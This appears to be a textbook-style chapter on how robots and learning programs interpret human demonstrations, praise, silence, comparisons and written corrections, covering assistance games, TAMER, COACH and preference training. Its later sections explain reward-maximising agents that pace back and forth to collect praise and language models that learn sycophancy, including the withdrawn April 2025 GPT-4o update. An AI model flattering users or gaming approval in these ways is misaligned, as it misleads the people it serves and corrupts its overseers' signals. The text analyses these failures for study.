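The calculation about the squeaking toy in the previous section used a model from Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. In its full form, the model has one more parameter, α, which measures how strongly the teacher favours the best examples:

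P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

When α is 0, the teacher picks any true example at random, and as α grows, she settles on the single best one. The toy calculation set α to 1 and stopped after a few rounds, but the full model repeats the calculation until the numbers stop changing. It can reach different stable solutions depending on where it starts, so a person and a robot with different starting assumptions could interpret the same example differently.

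Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a game about rectangles. Eighteen of them first acted as teachers, marking points inside or outside a rectangle to help a learner work out where it was. Two points in opposite corners fix a rectangle almost exactly, while two in the middle fit many rectangles. After adjustment for area, 87% of the teachers' inside points were in the corners, and 97% of their outside points were in the band closest to the edge. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points also drew rectangles with the points in the corners. Students in a comparison group did not, but they had picked the points themselves, so the groups differed in more than their beliefs about a teacher.

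Later studies found similar choices in richer tasks. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked 151 people to make necklaces that would teach a learner certain bead patterns. The teachers made simpler necklaces than chance would produce, and a model that prefers examples with few alternative interpretations reproduced this tendency.

In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026), 60 people placed identical-looking keys on trays to help a player guess which door each key opened. Their choices correlated only weakly (0.316) with a model in which people choose the most convenient tray, but strongly (0.954) with one in which they also try to inform the player. Fifty other people then guessed which door each key opened. When a key lay halfway between two doors, they favoured the right-hand door, apparently because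 a helpful person would have used a tray on the left for the left-hand one. Across all the layouts, however, a model based only on distance matched their guesses well (0.906), and adding the helper's intentions improved the match only to 0.949. As in the tile game, the evidence is strong that people teach with the learner in mind, but a simple interpretation of their actions works nearly as well as a sophisticated one.

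### Literal and pragmatic learners

A literal learner assumes that the tutor is simply doing the task. It combines Bayes' rule with P_do, the noisy-rational choice of someone who ignores her audience:

P_literal(g | d) ∝ P_do(d | g) · P(g)

A pedagogical tutor chooses demonstrations for what a literal learner will conclude from them:

P_show(d | g) ∝ P_literal(g | d)^α

A pragmatic learner assumes that it has such a tutor:

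P_pragmatic(g | d) ∝ P_show(d | g) · P(g)

Real tutors also care about finishing the task, so models of them usually add the value of the task to the value of informing the learner.

Suppose the tutor with the three blocks wants either a pair, with blue next to green, or all three blocks together. She can make the pair by moving blue or green, and someone who is simply doing the task will move each half the time. Only moving blue will bring all three together. A literal learner that starts from even odds and sees her move blue gives the pair a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.33. If she moves green, the learner can be certain that she wants the pair.

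With α at 1, a pedagogical tutor who wants the pair gives moving blue a weight of 0.33 and moving green a weight of 1, so she moves blue only one time in four. A pragmatic learner that sees her move blue lowers the probability of the pair to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2, because she would probably have moved green if she had wanted the pair. This is a better inference if she is teaching. If she isn't, she would choose between blue and green at random when she wants the pair, so the learner has read too much into her choice.

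### Training a tutor and a learner together

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built both sides of this exchange as programs that control simulated robot arms. There are 35 possible goals, each an arrangement of three blocks, such as a stack or a pyramid. The programs represent each goal as a list of which blocks are close together and which are on top of others.

They train the tutor first. It picks a goal, tries to achieve it and, if it succeeds, checks whether an onlooker could have guessed the goal. To do this, it takes each possible goal in turn and multiplies the probabilities that its own policy π would have given to the actions it just took:

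P(d | g) = π(a₁ | s₁, g) · π(a₂ | s₂, g) · … · π(aₙ | sₙ, g)

Bayes' rule turns these products into probabilities for the goals. If the inferred goal is the one the tutor was pursuing, the tutor adds 1 to its reward, so training favours movements that both achieve the goal and reveal it. A "naive" tutor trains the same way without the bonus.

The learner then trains in repeated rounds:

1. The tutor picks a goal that the learner has already come across and demonstrates it.
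2. The learner guesses the goal with the same calculation, using its own policy in place of the tutor's.
3. The tutor tells it whether the guess is right. If it is, the learner keeps the demonstration to learn from.
4. The learner tries to achieve the goal it guessed.
5. If it succeeds, a pragmatic learner tries to infer the goal from its own movements, and adds 1 to its reward if it gets the answer right. A literal learner skips this step.

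The learner already knows its own goal, but the bonus in the last step helps it infer the tutor's. It interprets a demonstration by working out what it would have done itself, so if it moves in much the same way for two different goals, it can't tell which one the tutor is pursuing. The bonus makes its movements for different goals more distinct.

The pedagogical tutor learned to give less ambiguous demonstrations, as intended. In 500 situations chosen to be ambiguous, its demonstrations of two different goals ended in the same arrangement 9% of the time, compared with 64% for the naive tutor. The learners' results depended heavily on how many demonstrations they got.

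| Tutor | Learner | Goal inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goal reached, 100 per goal | Goal inferred, 1,000 per goal | Goal reached, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 31% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Naive | Pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 85% | 97% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the two bonuses together more than double the rate of correct guesses, and the learner's bonus contributes more than the tutor's. With 1,000, even a tutor and learner with neither bonus do well. The researchers also trained a separate neural network to predict goals from demonstrations. With 100 pedagogical demonstrations per goal, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 69% for the learner's own policy. With 1,000, it nearly matched that policy.

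However, a hundred demonstrations for each of 35 goals is 3,500 in all, which would take a human tutor almost ten hours at ten seconds each. With only ten demonstrations per goal, no combination mastered all the goals. The programs also had identical bodies, and the tutor indicated after every demonstration whether the guess was right. The method requires a finite list of goals, because the learner calculates a probability for each one.

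The word "pragmatic" also means something different here from the formal definition. This learner has no model of the tutor and doesn't assume that she chose her movements to inform it. It is a literal learner that has trained itself to behave in ways that are easier to interpret. Its success supports adding the bonus, but not assuming that human tutors are pedagogical.

In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022), the same researchers did build such an assumption into a toy version of the system, where the agents draw two balls from a box of mostly purple ones. If, five times in a row, the tutor makes draws that would be improbable for someone picking at random, the learner concludes that she is avoiding purple for a reason and that purple balls don't help with any goal. This rule helped when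 the tutor was pedagogical, the case it had been written for.

### Assistance games

An assistance game treats the person and the robot as a team. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal, but only the person knows the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the game as a formal definition of the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people value.

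A game of this kind specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the possible goals and their initial probabilities, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; g) that depends on the state, both players' actions and the goal. The robot watches the person, updates its beliefs about the goal and acts. Together they try to maximise their total reward.

The person doesn't need a rule telling her to teach. If she acts exactly as she would alone, the robot learns slowly and both of them lose reward. This is why the best way to act alone is not in general the best way to act in the team, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same result in a simulated cooking task. When the researchers solved the whole game, the simulated person chose her actions to teach the robot the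 recipe, and the team did better than one in which the robot took her actions literally.

Solving the whole game is very hard because the person has to consider how each action will change the robot's beliefs, and the robot has to take into account that she has done so. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) therefore borrows a model of human teaching from cognitive science. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) points out that this approach picks the best action for each goal separately, so two goals can end up with the same action, which doesn't help the robot tell them apart.

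### When every action leads to the wrong shape

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) identified a class of assistance games that a robot can solve quickly, and illustrated it with blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds a block, and then the robot adds one. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each block earns a point if it fits her goal and loses a point if it doesn't.

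| Human's block | Robot's block | Score if she wants the wide shape | Score if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose that she wants the wide shape, and that the robot gave this a probability b before she moved. She puts her block at the side, which is the only right move for the wide shape. But someone who wanted the tall shape could equally well start at the side or on top. A literal robot therefore expects to see "side" with probability 1 if she wants the wide shape and 1/2 if she wants the tall one, even if it thinks she never makes a mistake. Its new belief in the wide shape is

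b · 1 / (b · 1 + (1 − b) · 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.2, the belief rises to 0.4 / 1.2, or 0.33. The robot still assigns the tall shape twice the probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she starts on top instead, the robot assigns the tall shape a probability of 1 and completes it with the side block. She gets the tall shape wherever she starts whenever b is below 1/3, because 2b / (1 + b) is then less than 1/2.

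The same limit applies whenever the right action for the true goal is also a right action for a rival goal. If k actions are equally good for the true goal and m for the rival, a literal robot that starts with belief b in the true goal can reach a belief of at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). Assuming that people are more careful doesn't raise this limit, since the calculation already assumes that they are perfect.

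A pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling by considering why someone who wanted the tall shape would start at the side. It models her as planning for a literal robot that usually picks the better move but sometimes slips. With b at 0.2 and β at 1 for the imagined robot, that robot would wrongly follow a side block with another side block 34% of the time, because it would still be unsure of the goal. After a block on top, it would be certain that she wants the tall shape and would slip only 12% of the time. If she wants the tall shape, starting on top is therefore better, averaging 1.76 points against 1.32 for starting at the side. If she wants the wide shape, starting at the side is better, averaging 0.68 points against −0.24.

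Starting at the side now signals the wide shape, and starting at the top signals the tall one. A pragmatic robot that sees her start at the side becomes certain she wants the wide shape and completes it, however unlikely it thought that shape beforehand. This argument works only if the imagined robot sometimes slips. If it never did, someone who wanted the tall shape would score 2 from either start and have no reason to prefer one.

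The proof needs three conditions. First, every goal must have at least one best signal, and no two goals may share one. Second, the team must still be able to reach the best possible score after the human sends the signal. Third, both players must be almost perfectly rational and know the robot's starting beliefs, since the human has to prefer the right signal even when its advantage is tiny.

That last condition is hard to meet. In the example with b at 0.2, if the human's own β is 5, seeing "side" raises the robot's belief in the wide shape to about 0.71, which is enough. If her β is 1, the belief rises only to 0.31, and the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape, as the literal one does. The first two conditions are easy to check. Lazarski and Fisac give a procedure that tests whether a game meets them and, if it does, finds the solution about as fast as if the robot had known the goal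 all along.

### The case against assuming a teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already asked what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. In their example, a robot trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass sees a person keep to the pavement. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, concludes that walking on the grass is almost certainly forbidden, because a teacher would have crossed it if that were allowed. But someone just walking home might have taken the pavement anyway.

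They proved that the following order holds in every game where human and robot share a reward, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. a pragmatic robot with a pedagogical human
2. a literal robot with a pedagogical human
3. a literal robot with a literal human
4. a pragmatic robot with a literal human

The proof has three steps. A pedagogical human does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is by definition that human's best partner. A pedagogical human also does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human would, because the pedagogical human adapts to the robot. Finally, a literal human does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is that human's best partner. So a robot that mistakes teaching for an ordinary demonstration does at least as well, on average, as one that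 mistakes an ordinary demonstration for teaching.

The block game agrees with this. With b at 0.2, the average scores are as follows if the pedagogical human sends her signals perfectly:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogical human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot always gets the wide shape right, but if a literal human wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side, the robot builds the wide one.

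Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on real people's paths from the coloured-tile game. As the theory predicts, a pragmatic robot did worse with people who were just playing than a literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations with ideal teachers, the pragmatic robot had done better. The pragmatic robot used a leading model of teaching from cognitive science, with parameters that other researchers had chosen to fit human demonstrations.

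Part of the explanation is that people vary. The pedagogical model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were supposed to be teaching. When the researchers simulated that mix of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still ahead in the simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

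A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily fix this. When the pragmatic robot assumed a mixture of teaching and ordinary behaviour, it predicted people's moves far better but inferred their goals no better. Milli and Dragan illustrate how this can happen with nine invented observations, three of people with goal A and six of people with goal B. One person with goal A and two with goal B take the same ambiguous action. A model with the correct frequencies gives this action a probability of one-third under either goal, so seeing it leaves the two goals equally likely. A worse model that wrongly puts the probability at two-thirds under goal B makes B twice as likely as A, and B is the right answer for two of the three people. If a designer picks the model that best predicts what people do next, the robot may therefore get worse at inferring what they want.

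### What the 2026 result changes

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, even if its model of her is wrong. This is true in the block game. When b is below 1/3, nothing she does will get the wide shape from the literal robot. With the pragmatic robot, she gets the wide shape by starting at the side and the tall one by starting on top. They call the pragmatic robot corrigible because she can redirect it. If she gets the wrong shape once, she can learn how to ask for the right one.

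The reply doesn't refute the 2019 theorem, which compares average scores when the human's behaviour is fixed, because the reply concerns what the human could achieve if she adapted. It also includes no human data. The block game is a calculation, and nobody has shown that real users would discover the convention.

The more unusual the goal, the more people must be teaching for the pragmatic robot to score higher on average. When b is 0.2, over half of the people must be teaching. When b is 0.05, almost nine in ten must be, because nearly everyone wants the tall shape and the robot will misread many of them. When b is above 1/3, the two robots behave identically. If 70% of people teach, as in the tile data, the pragmatic robot scores higher than the other robot when b is 0.2 but lower when b is 0.05.

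The objection rests on a theorem with few assumptions and on recordings of real behaviour. It is stronger for a robot that watches many different people, mostly strangers, who demonstrate things in passing. The reply is stronger where the same few people use a robot repeatedly, the possible goals are few and have distinct signals, and users need to be able to get an unusual result when they want one. An assembly station with a trained operator might meet these conditions, but a kitchen full of guests would not.

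### Which learner to build

For most robots, a literal learner is the better starting point. It still benefits from good teaching, and it does less damage without it. Adding the training bonus that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues used requires no assumptions about the tutor's intentions, but the bonus still needs testing with human tutors.

After that, it may be more useful to help the tutor give better demonstrations. In the tile game, people gave more informative demonstrations simply because they knew someone would learn from them. A robot could tell its user that it is learning and display its current guess about the goal, so she can see when a demonstration is ambiguous and choose a clearer one. Milli and Dragan suggest that a simpler robot may even be easier to teach, since people can better predict what it will conclude.

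A designer who wants a pragmatic learner should first check that every goal has its own signal and that the signals take no extra effort to give, and then tell users what the signals are. It is also worth recording demonstrations from the robot's intended users and comparing how often each kind of learner infers the right goal, because the learner whose model best predicts people's movements may not be the best at inferring their goals.

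The robot can also ask the human, "wide or tall?" When she starts at the side in the block game, a literal robot with b at 0.2 has an expected score of 1.33 if it builds the tall shape, and would score 2 if it knew which shape she wanted. Asking is worthwhile if the trouble it causes her is worth less than the difference, about two-thirds of a point.

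## Interpreting praise, blame and correction

Suppose a woman is teaching a robot to build towers, and she says "good" when it sets down a blue block. The word doesn't show the robot how to build a tower, so the robot has to interpret it. It could treat "good" as a reward and try to collect as many as possible. It could treat it as a judgment of its last movement, and repeat that movement the next time the blocks look the same. Or it could treat it as evidence of what she wants, in which case one "good" for a wide block at the bottom might change how it builds every later tower.

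If the robot has only one choice to make, such as which of two blocks to pick up, it will choose the praised one under any of these interpretations. The interpretations lead to different behaviour once a task has several steps, and experiments suggest that people's praise works badly when treated as a reward.

### Teaching a simulated cook

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could turn between a shelf, a table and an oven, and could pick objects up, put them down and use one on another. People could send it a positive or negative message at any time by dragging a bar, and could click on an object to show that the message was about that object. The program ignored these clicks and treated every message as an ordinary reward, but 17 of the 18 people still taught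 Sophie the task.

On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still making many mistakes, so her improvement doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Some said she would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people gave up on negative messages because Sophie didn't visibly react to them, and proposed having her undo her last action when scolded.

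The instructions ruled out telling Sophie what to do, but people tried anyway. Fifteen of the 18 praised the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. There was nothing to praise yet, so this makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. The program couldn't use the hint and credited the praise to what Sophie had already done. If she had just put the flour down in the wrong place, she became more likely to do so again. People evidently want a separate way to point at the next object, and providing one would prevent this error.

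### Why the dog never reaches the house

Suppose a dog is three steps from its house. Its owner gives it +1 for each step towards the house and −0.5 for each step away, and the lesson ends when it goes in. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight in is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97

If the dog instead steps forward, steps back and repeats this for ever, it gets

1 − 0.5 · 0.99 + 0.99² − 0.5 · 0.99³ + … = (1 − 0.495) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25.4

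A dog that maximises reward will therefore pace back and forth. Even when the dog is on the doorstep, going in gives it a reward of 1, while stepping back, stepping forward and then going in gives it −0.5 + 0.99 + 0.98, or 1.47. Yet with each signal, the owner fairly judged the step the dog had just taken.

The owner could fix this by subtracting a full point for each step back, which reduces the value of pacing to about 0.5. A short-sighted learner would also avoid the problem. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75, which makes pacing worth 1.43 and going straight in worth 2.31. This may help explain why people could teach her to bake. However, such a learner gives little weight to distant results, because a reward ten steps away counts for only about 0.06 of its full value.

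In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people avoid creating such loops. They had 39 people train cartoon dogs to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. Each of 24 dogs took one step, and the person responded on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding and praise to a few treats. People also judged whether a dog would like certain mixtures, such as two scoldings followed by three praises. Thirty-six of the 39 created at least one loop that, by their own judgments, a dog would find rewarding overall.

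In later experiments, people taught programs that actually learned from their responses. Some programs maximised reward, while others treated each response as a statement about whether the action was right. All of them learned to stay on the path, but people had much more success teaching the complete task to the programs that treated responses as statements. People kept praising the reward-maximisers for steps along the path, even as these programs paced back and forth to collect more praise. The programs that were better at maximising reward tended to learn the task worse. The results were much the same when the pupil was a cartoon four-year-old named Alex.

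Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate. Some people may instead have meant to offer an incentive but not noticed the loop, or noticed the pacing but not been able to work out its cause. Either way, a designer shouldn't build a robot that simply collects praise.

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the message. Ho and colleagues also describe older studies in which the effect of praise depended on what the teacher knew. If the teacher didn't know how able the learner was, people took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. If the teacher did know, people took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because a teacher who praises ordinary work doesn't expect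 much. This fits Sigaud and colleagues' claim that children consider who produced a signal, for whom and why.

### Predicting the trainer's judgement

An early remedy was for the agent to learn what its trainer approves of. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, called their version TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It works as follows:

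1. The agent predicts how much praise each available action would get in the current state.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer responds, the agent compares her response with its prediction and adjusts the prediction.
4. If she doesn't respond, it changes nothing, because she may have stopped watching.

A dog trained with TAMER doesn't pace back and forth, because it chooses each step only by the praise for that step, and a step forward gets more than a step back. This relies on the trainer, rather than the agent, to consider the long-term effects of each action.

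People also respond late, so a fast agent may have done several things before they press the button. In one task, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that a response comes 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the action it refers to, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the trainer presses the button just as a new action begins, the latest completed action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

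Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. An earlier learning program had needed 120 games to reach 50. Programs that learned without a trainer did far better, with the best clearing more than half a million lines, but they needed thousands of games. In a second task, 19 people trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. Their agents beat a well-tuned reinforcement-learning program for the first five attempts, after which the two were about equal. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the others.

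TAMER would work poorly with some of the people in Ho and colleagues' first experiment. Sixteen of the 39 followed a pattern of praising steps onto the path even if the dog was walking the wrong way. A TAMER agent would then predict similar praise for going forward and going back. Another difficulty is that trainers may raise their standards as the agent improves, which Knox and Stone suspected but had not tested.

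### Praise for getting better

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that the same action can get praise or blame depending on what the learner did before. Their participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. In the first two rounds, the dog crossed the squares, took a detour around them or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of the detour an average of 9.8 if the dog had been crossing the squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route.

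The researchers proposed that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the value of taking action a in state s, and V is the value of what the learner would do there on average. Suppose dropping a block is worth 0, placing it crookedly 6 and placing it straight 10. If the robot has always dropped its blocks, a crooked placement has an advantage of 6. Once it places half its blocks crookedly and drops the rest, V is 3 and the advantage falls to 3. When it nearly always places them straight, V is close to 10 and a crooked block has an advantage of about −4. The woman might therefore praise a crooked block on Monday and say "no" to an identical one on Friday without contradicting herself.

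Their algorithm, COACH, uses feedback to adjust the policy directly:

change in θ = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, f is the feedback, and α sets the size of each change. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which θ should move to make the action more likely. Praise moves the policy that way, blame moves it the other way, and silence leaves it alone. The division by π prevents frequent actions from gaining an advantage merely because they come up more often. If the feedback matches the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change would make it better.

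This assumes that the trainer can tell what the learner currently tends to do. The participants in Ho and colleagues' second set of experiments were good at this. Their ratings of a dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability, though they were worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before (0.44). But their praise didn't fade as fast as the theory predicts. After a dog had done the whole task perfectly for seven days, people still gave its correct steps about 0.43 out of 1, when the advantage of those steps should have been close to zero. This does little harm in COACH, because the extra praise only strengthens what the dog already does.

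MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action about 30 times a second. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that combined several parts. TAMER could also unlearn a behaviour when rewards became less frequent. After many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, a single reward for staying still made the robot move away, because one reward was less than TAMER had predicted. The only trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to teach this way, so the results don't show how well ordinary users would do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later version of COACH that learned directly from the images in the game Minecraft instead of from features that researchers had chosen by hand.

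### What silence means

TAMER and COACH both learn nothing when the trainer is silent. But her silence suggests that a move was bad if she usually praises good moves and ignores bad ones, and that it was good if she speaks up only when something goes wrong. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a learner that takes this into account.

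Their model has three parameters: ε is the probability that the trainer misjudges an action, μ₊ is the probability that she stays silent when she thinks the action was right, and μ₋ is the probability that she stays silent when she thinks it was wrong. The probability of silence is then

after a right action: (1 − ε) · μ₊ + ε · μ₋

after a wrong action: ε · μ₊ + (1 − ε) · μ₋

Suppose the trainer misjudges one action in ten, and stays silent about 10% of the actions she approves of and 90% of those she disapproves of. Silence then follows 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. The table shows what a robot that starts with even odds that its action was right should conclude from her silence, depending on the kind of trainer it thinks she is.

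| Trainer's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Probability that the action was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises success, ignores mistakes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Criticises mistakes, ignores success | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Comments on nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

If a robot is wrong about whether a trainer tends to go quiet after right actions or wrong ones, it will take her silence to mean the opposite of what she intended. Loftin and colleagues therefore made a second version of their program that infers this habit during training. Once explicit feedback has made the right action clear in some situations, the program checks which actions she tends to meet with silence in those situations.

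The two groups of trainers used praise and punishment very differently. Among volunteers, some of them recruited from dog-training communities, 125 of 227 training sessions relied mainly on praise, 93 used both praise and punishment, and only six relied mainly on punishment. Among paid online workers, who earned a bonus if the agent learned well, 446 of 519 sessions used both and only 59 relied mainly on praise. An agent with a fixed assumption that suited one group would have misinterpreted much of the other group's feedback.

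Both versions of the program learned from less feedback than programs that treated feedback as a number to maximise. But the task was simple. A cartoon dog chose which edge of the screen to run to, and its choice had no effect on what appeared next. The trainers were also sitting at a screen for the purpose of training the dog. In a kitchen, the woman may be silent because she is on the phone, so the robot should treat her silence as feedback only if it has reason to think she is watching.

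### From buttons to comparisons

Developers of language models now rely mostly on preference training, which uses comparisons between answers, instead of a trainer who presses buttons while the agent works. A common method trains a second model to give each answer a score r, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time.

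Comparisons avoid several of the problems above. The rater sees both answers at once, so it matters less whether she is generous with praise or has become stricter since last week. She also has to choose one, so the agent doesn't have to interpret silence. The scoring model, much like TAMER's predictions, estimates what a person would approve of.

The difference comes in the next step, when developers train the language model to get the highest score it can, which again makes human approval a quantity to maximise. The model is no longer likely to pace back and forth in front of a house, but it will learn to produce anything that raters reliably like, whether or not they were right to like it.

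### Learning from what people write

A comparison also contains no reasons. When the woman says "No, lower", she rejects what the robot did and tells it what to do instead. "Use the wide one at the bottom" is even more useful, because it applies to towers that the robot hasn't tried yet.

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) studied how people mix these forms when they can write whatever they want. The study had 104 pairs, each with a learner and a teacher. In each round, the learner steered a robot for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes, and then the teacher, who alone could see what the shapes were worth, sent chat messages. Messages judging the learner's behaviour ("Good job") appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions of what was valuable in 34%, and instructions such as "Top left would have been better" in 6%. Teachers tended to start with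 descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

The researchers then built a program that learns from all three forms. It first measures how positive or negative a message is, and then works out which features the message is about. For praise, these are the features of whatever the learner collected. For an instruction, they are the features of the objects it should have collected, and for a description they are the ones the teacher names. The program then looks for feature values w that explain the teacher's tone:

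tone ≈ f₁ · w₁ + f₂ · w₂ + …

Each f is the share of the message that concerns one feature. With the researchers' settings, the program begins with a standard deviation of 5 for the value of each kind of object. If the teacher writes "pink squares are good", the standard deviation for pink squares falls to 0.7. If she writes "good job" after the learner has collected equal numbers of two kinds, it falls only to 3.6 for each. The program then has a quite accurate estimate of their average value, but it can't determine which of the two earned the praise.

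Another 148 people taught one of three programs live. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Program as described above | 34.7 |
| Same program with two extra assumptions | 42.8 |
| Neural network trained on the recorded chats | 35.0 |
| Human learners | 44.3 |

The two extra assumptions concern what people leave unsaid. If a teacher writes only "pink circles", the better program treats this as praise for pink circles and lowers its estimate of every feature she doesn't mention, assuming she would have mentioned anything important. The children who stopped exploring the squeaking toy made a similar inference. Both inferences can be wrong if the teacher has forgotten something. The human learners had some extra help because they could see their score after each round.

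The program needed hand-written lists of words for the colours, shapes and corners in the game. A language model can read the comment directly, and *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) describes several methods that use this ability. In one, the model revises its answer in response to a person's comment, and developers then train it on the revised answers. In another, an agent stores comments and looks them up when choosing what to do. Stored comments can take effect at once and are easy to delete, but they help only if the agent finds the right one. Training on revisions can improve the model's first attempts, which Song and colleagues also aimed to do in their 2026 work on text feedback.

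Training on revisions assumes the corrections were right. If one in ten of a tutor's corrections is wrong and the model always complies, one in ten of its new training examples teaches it a mistake. The model also practices giving way whenever somebody objects.

### Learning to please the tutor

A model is sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful to them. It has then learned to win the tutor's approval instead of serving the tutor's aim. This can happen even if people approve of correct answers more often than wrong ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that users give a thumbs-up to these proportions of a model's answers:

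| | Answer agrees with the user | Answer contradicts the user |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong answer | 70% | 20% |

Users here prefer correct answers in both columns. But when a user is mistaken, the model can give either a wrong answer that agrees with the user, which 70% will like, or a correct one that contradicts the user, which 60% will like. If users are right 80% of the time, a model that always answers correctly gets a thumbs-up for 84% of its answers. A model that always agrees gets 86%, even though a fifth of its answers are wrong. Training for approval favours the second model, and a developer who looked only at the ratings would think the model had improved.

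In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and users who tried it before the full release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

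Treating approval as evidence instead of reward would help. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before the user responds. Using the numbers in the table, a thumbs-up for an answer that agrees with the user raises the probability that it is correct from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. A thumbs-up for an answer that contradicts the user raises it to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Praise for repeating the user's opinion is therefore weak evidence, and a learner can give it less weight.

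The learner needs a fairly good estimate of such a table, so somebody has to check independently which answers were correct. Developers can do this for arithmetic or code, but it is harder for advice about a marriage or a business plan. They can also ask for feedback later, once the user knows how things turned out, or ask someone who doesn't know what the user believes. The woman with the blocks could wait to see whether the tower stays up before she says "good".

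## Modelling the tutor and deciding whom to trust

A woman puts the wide block in the left drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, her son moves it to the right drawer and puts a narrow one in its place. She comes back and tells the robot, "Start with the one on the left." If the robot follows her words literally, it will build on the narrow block. If it has kept track of what she saw, it can work out that she means the wide one and fetch it from the right drawer.

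Theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend, can help a learner choose its tutors as well as understand them. A robot that knows the woman has built dozens of towers but has never used the new oven can follow her advice about towers and look elsewhere for advice about the oven. It can also tell when watching her would waste time.

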